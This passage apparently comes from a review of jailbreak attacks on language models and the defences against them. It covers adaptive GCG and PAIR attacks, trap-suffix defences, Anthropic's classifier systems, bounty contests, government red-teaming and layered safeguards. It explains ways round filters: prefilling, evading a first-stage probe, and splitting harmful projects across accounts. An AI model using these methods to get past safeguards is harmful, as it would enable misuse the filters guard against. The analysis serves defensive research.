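The next table compares these attacks with ones made for the undefended models. In both cases the defence training used only plain harmful and harmless requests. The figures are the shares of attacks that the defended model did not reject.

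| Defended model | GCG, made for the undefended model | GCG, adapted | PAIR, made for the undefended model | PAIR, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 7.2% | 28.5% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 5.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.7% | 9.8% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 10.6% |

Adapting the attacks nearly tripled their average success rate, from 5.3% to 14.8%. On Llama, PAIR succeeded 28.5% of the time without the defence and 21.7% with it, so most of the apparent protection disappeared once PAIR received the defended model's replies.

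The GCG figures probably understate what an attacker could do. GCG got past the undefended Vicuna-13B only 28% of the time in this test, whereas a separate group, whose defence is described below, reached 71% on the same model. Different requests and judges may explain part of the gap, but an attack that often fails against an undefended model is a poor test of a defended one. The tests also left out prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. This would be worth testing because the rescaling stops once the model starts to write.

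The training made the models only slightly less useful. They gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary instructions, down from 99.1%, and wrongly refused 10.3% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 8.6%. The average MMLU score barely changed in a version trained on a mixture of attacks.

### Traps for the search

Some defences try to mislead the attacker. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses several cooperating models to keep an attacker busy in a deceptive conversation, and reports low success rates for its own adaptive prompts. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead misleads the search for adversarial suffixes.

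They choose 100 trap suffixes made of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, and fine-tune the model so that a search drifts towards them. One part of the training works on the gradient estimates that GCG uses to pick promising token swaps. If *G*[*v*] is the estimated change in the attacker's loss from swapping in token *v*, and *v*\* is a trap token, the penalty is

max(0, *G*[*v*\*] − min<sub>*v* ≠ *v*\*</sub> *G*[*v*] + 0.19)

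If the best ordinary token has an estimate of −0.5 and the trap token has one of −0.3, the penalty is 0.39. It reaches zero only when the trap's estimate falls to −0.69, which makes the trap look clearly better than any other swap. Training also teaches the model to respond to a trap suffix with a safe answer that contains no refusal, because some attacks stop once refusals disappear. If a search still succeeds, the trap tokens in its suffix should reveal the attack.

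Du and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 53% to 1%. But they count an attack as successful only if it gets a harmful answer and its suffix contains no trap token. The table shows the two conditions separately. It covers 100 harmful requests on each of three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, for a total of 300 cases per attack.

| Attack | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, with traps | Of these, no trap token in the suffix |
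|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| Probe, a faster GCG | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| Transfer, designed to work across models | 208 | 91 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 1 |
| JSAA, a random search | 256 | 15 | 5 |

The models gave harmful answers in 8.3% of attempts. The 1% figure is fair only if the provider blocks every prompt containing a trap token. If the provider only records these prompts, the attacker still gets the answer.

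Although the training deliberately distorts gradients, two results suggest that the defence does more than mask them. AutoDAN and JSAA, which use no gradients, succeeded far less often against the defended models. Suffixes made for the undefended models also stopped working on the defended ones, but many should still have worked if the training had only hidden successful inputs from gradient searches. The scoring rule can't explain this result, because these suffixes carried no traps.

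The gradient-free results are weaker evidence than they look, though. AutoDAN stops searching once an answer contains no refusal, and at least 96% of the successes it reported against the defended models were false. An informed attacker could use a judge model to check the answers and continue searching after a false success. JSAA's search was guided by the probability of a target text, which the traps also distort. An attacking model such as PAIR, which reads the answers and rewords the request, would not depend on that probability. Du and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they place attacks that work purely through the meaning of a prompt outside the scope of the defence.

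Du and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only with GCG on Qwen. In one test, the attacker knew some or all of the traps and avoided them, but GCG failed on all 25 requests, even with the full list. However, in another test with 25 requests, GCG succeeded only 16% of the time on the undefended model, so there were few successful attacks to prevent. Zero successes in 25 attempts rule out only success rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. GCG also tried 64 candidates per round, an eighth of the usual number. When they extended the search from 2,000 to 4,000 steps, the loss fell by another 11% without a success, so it is unclear whether the search had finished.

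The same small test makes it hard to tell which part of the training matters. GCG still failed on all 25 requests after any one or two of the four trap terms were removed, including the one that distorts gradients.

Tracing depends on keeping the list of traps secret. When the attacker knew a fifth of the traps, 64% of the suffixes still contained one, but none did when the attacker knew them all. An attacker might work out part of the list by running many searches and noting which rare tokens keep turning up. Changing the list requires training the model again.

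The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points, with the largest drop on Vicuna. The check for traps flags any prompt that contains even one trap token, so it can also flag ordinary prompts. On Vicuna, it would have flagged at least a tenth of the ordinary text samples that Du and colleagues examined.

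## Safeguards in deployed AI services

Du and colleagues' traps work best only if someone blocks every prompt that contains a trap token. A company that runs a model for its customers can do that, because its software handles each request before it reaches the model and each answer after it leaves the model. The table lists the main measures available to such a company.

| Measure on the provider's servers | What the attacker loses | What still works |
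|---|---|---|
| Breaking typed special tokens into ordinary ones | The ability to type a RESPOND token or forge a role marker | Look-alike markers in ordinary text |
| Withholding token probabilities and logit bias | A finely graded score to search with, and a direct way to suppress a safety token | Searches that use only the text of the replies, and inputs made on an open model |
| Rejecting prefilled answers | Control over the opening words | Prompts and suffixes that make the model write the opening itself |
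| Stopping answers in the provider's own software | The option of removing the check | Inputs that keep the check from firing |
| Adding separate classifiers | A target with only one set of weights | Inputs that fool every model at once |
| Limiting queries and closing accounts | Cheap practice on the real system | Practice on a similar model, or spread over many accounts |

Query limits and account closures particularly hinder automated searches. If a provider closed an account after 20 blocked requests and its safeguards blocked nearly every query, an 800-query search like Nasr and colleagues' would use up about 40 accounts. But an attacker who prepares a suffix on an open model, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-4o, may need only a few queries to the real service. A limit on blocked requests also counts only the attempts that the safeguards detect.

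### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its production filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. A language model generated example requests and answers from the list, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the server stops sending text once the estimate passes a threshold, though the user may already have read the text sent before then.

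About 183 people then tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by these classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had a description of the system and could earn up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. An answer passed if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. After a first submission, most participants could learn which of their answers had passed and try once more.

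In roughly 4,700 hours of work (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400), nobody answered all ten questions with one strategy. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers exploited the automatic grader and were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The classifiers in this contest refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial service. An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It cut the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Some of those jailbreaks targeted systems with classifiers, but the set was fixed in advance, and no contestants attacked the improved version. The low attack success rate under adaptive pressure was therefore measured on a different system from the low refusal rate.

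A server bug made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the ordinary software responsible for blocking it did not cut it off immediately.

### Reading the question and the answer together

If a user asks a detective chatbot whether the butler is the murderer and it answers "yes", a filter that reads only the answer would miss that the chatbot has revealed the murderer. Further testing found the same weakness in Anthropic's classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate filters for requests and answers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together.

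The final version of the system uses less compute than the earlier one. A linear probe scores the guarded model's activations at every token, which adds almost no compute. If the score passes a low threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the software acts on a weighted average of the two scores.

Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. A harmful conversation often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that beginning as harmful too. To avoid this, the training weights the loss at each token by the exponential formula that Bosco and Srinivasan used to repair their probe, applied to the average score over the last 16 tokens with the constant set to 1. A token with an average of −3 gets about a four-hundredth of the weight of one with an average of 3, so low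 scores at the harmless beginning add little to the loss. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting makes a single confident false alarm add heavily to the loss, which suits a service where one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

Contestants tried to get four versions of the system to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapon. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

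| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

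In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, the last system had one such failure, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions. One failure is too few to rank this system above the others. At the first system's failure rate, the 198,000 attempts on the last system would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. This is better evidence of progress, although the questions and the bounty terms also changed.

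The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. All three rates include both justified and wrongful refusals.

Contestants' failure to break a system is also weak evidence that better-equipped attackers would fail. No contestant found an attack that made the third system answer all eight questions, but experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort.

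Attacks that get past the filters can make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. With two attacks of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%. The difference between these two scores suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

### What outside testers found

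Government testers often get more access than any customer. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute prototypes of its biology safeguards, versions of its models without some guardrails, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards so the testers could attack others separately. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the design in response.

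The effort needed to jailbreak models has risen. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of request, experts took 40 times as long to jailbreak the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and says the testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way.

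These gains apply only to the subjects a company has chosen to protect. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to the models' growing abilities, so a more capable model won't necessarily be harder to break.

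The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team took about six hours to break the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's newest ChatGPT from helping with hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The two accounts may describe the same result.

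Expert hours can also overstate how much effort later attacks take. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a search is automated, each further attack requires mostly computing and queries.

Safeguards differ widely between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models with a sample of common jailbreaks for weapons and hacking requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts steered the search by hand, the counts rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The two zeros show only that the common attacks tested failed, and FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum.

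Companies also test the model without its outer safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate a new model's improvement. For the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. The card also reports more informative tests, in which the attackers adapt over several messages and differ from those used in training. Astra improved on its predecessors in these tests too.

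### Harmless requests that the filters block

Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests so that its classifiers miss fewer dangerous ones. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* traces Fable 5's filters to the two classifier papers. But Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using rules about weapons, so that figure is weak evidence about Fable 5's hacking filters.

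When Fable 5's biology filter triggers, the service switches to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were unnecessary. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for hacking requests but reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

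Companies and governments can also disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic withdrew the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic said publicly that the reported bypass was narrow and gave no ability specific to its strongest models. In a later statement quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, it said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the model returned on 1 July with further restrictions.

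An attack success rate counts every harmful answer equally, so it doesn't settle such a dispute. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the first rating is zero, so is the provisional score. The Amazon finding would score at or near zero by Anthropic's account of it. The company has an interest in a low score, but the distinction is reasonable because an answer available from many other models adds little danger.

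By the same reasoning, a filter good enough for one model may be inadequate for a stronger one. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. It says that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

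### Whether layers multiply the attacker's work

The usual argument for several layers of safeguards is that an attack has to pass all of them. If three layers each let through one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. If all three let through the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding layers on a sample of their contestants' prompts. The safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier stopped about three quarters of the rest, leaving 0.5%. The layers clearly helped on this fixed sample, but nobody optimised new prompts against each combination.

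Detectors work better together when they are of different kinds. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks than using either alone. That test also used fixed attacks. An attacker who optimises against both detectors searches for inputs that fool both, however rare these are among ordinary jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues found inputs that fooled both a model and its filter.

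An attacker needs far fewer tries if they can tell which layer blocked an attempt and if a change that gets past one layer keeps working while they deal with the next. Three layers that each take about ten tries to get past then take about 30 in total, instead of 1,000. A provider can make it harder to tell which layer blocked an attempt by returning the same notice for all of them, though delays or partial answers may still reveal it.

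In some two-stage systems, an attacker needs to get past only one stage. In Anthropic's cheaper design, the second classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches it. To compensate, the probe triggers easily, and the second classifier can clear what it flags. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system refused 0.05%, so an attack has to look less suspicious to the probe than many harmless requests do.

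Closing accounts adds a different kind of protection because it works over time. OpenAI is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer, since it expects someone building a biological weapon to need help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument with a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6%.

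A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation, because a strategy that works at the first step will probably work at most of the others. The attacker then has to find it only once, ideally before the provider notices. This is why the companies ask contest entrants for one strategy that gets the model to answer many questions.

An attacker may also split a harmful project into requests that are each permissible and spread them over several conversations or accounts. Every safeguard that examines one exchange at a time can then work correctly and still let the whole project through. OpenAI includes this kind of attack in its threat model for Astra and says it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from more than one conversation.
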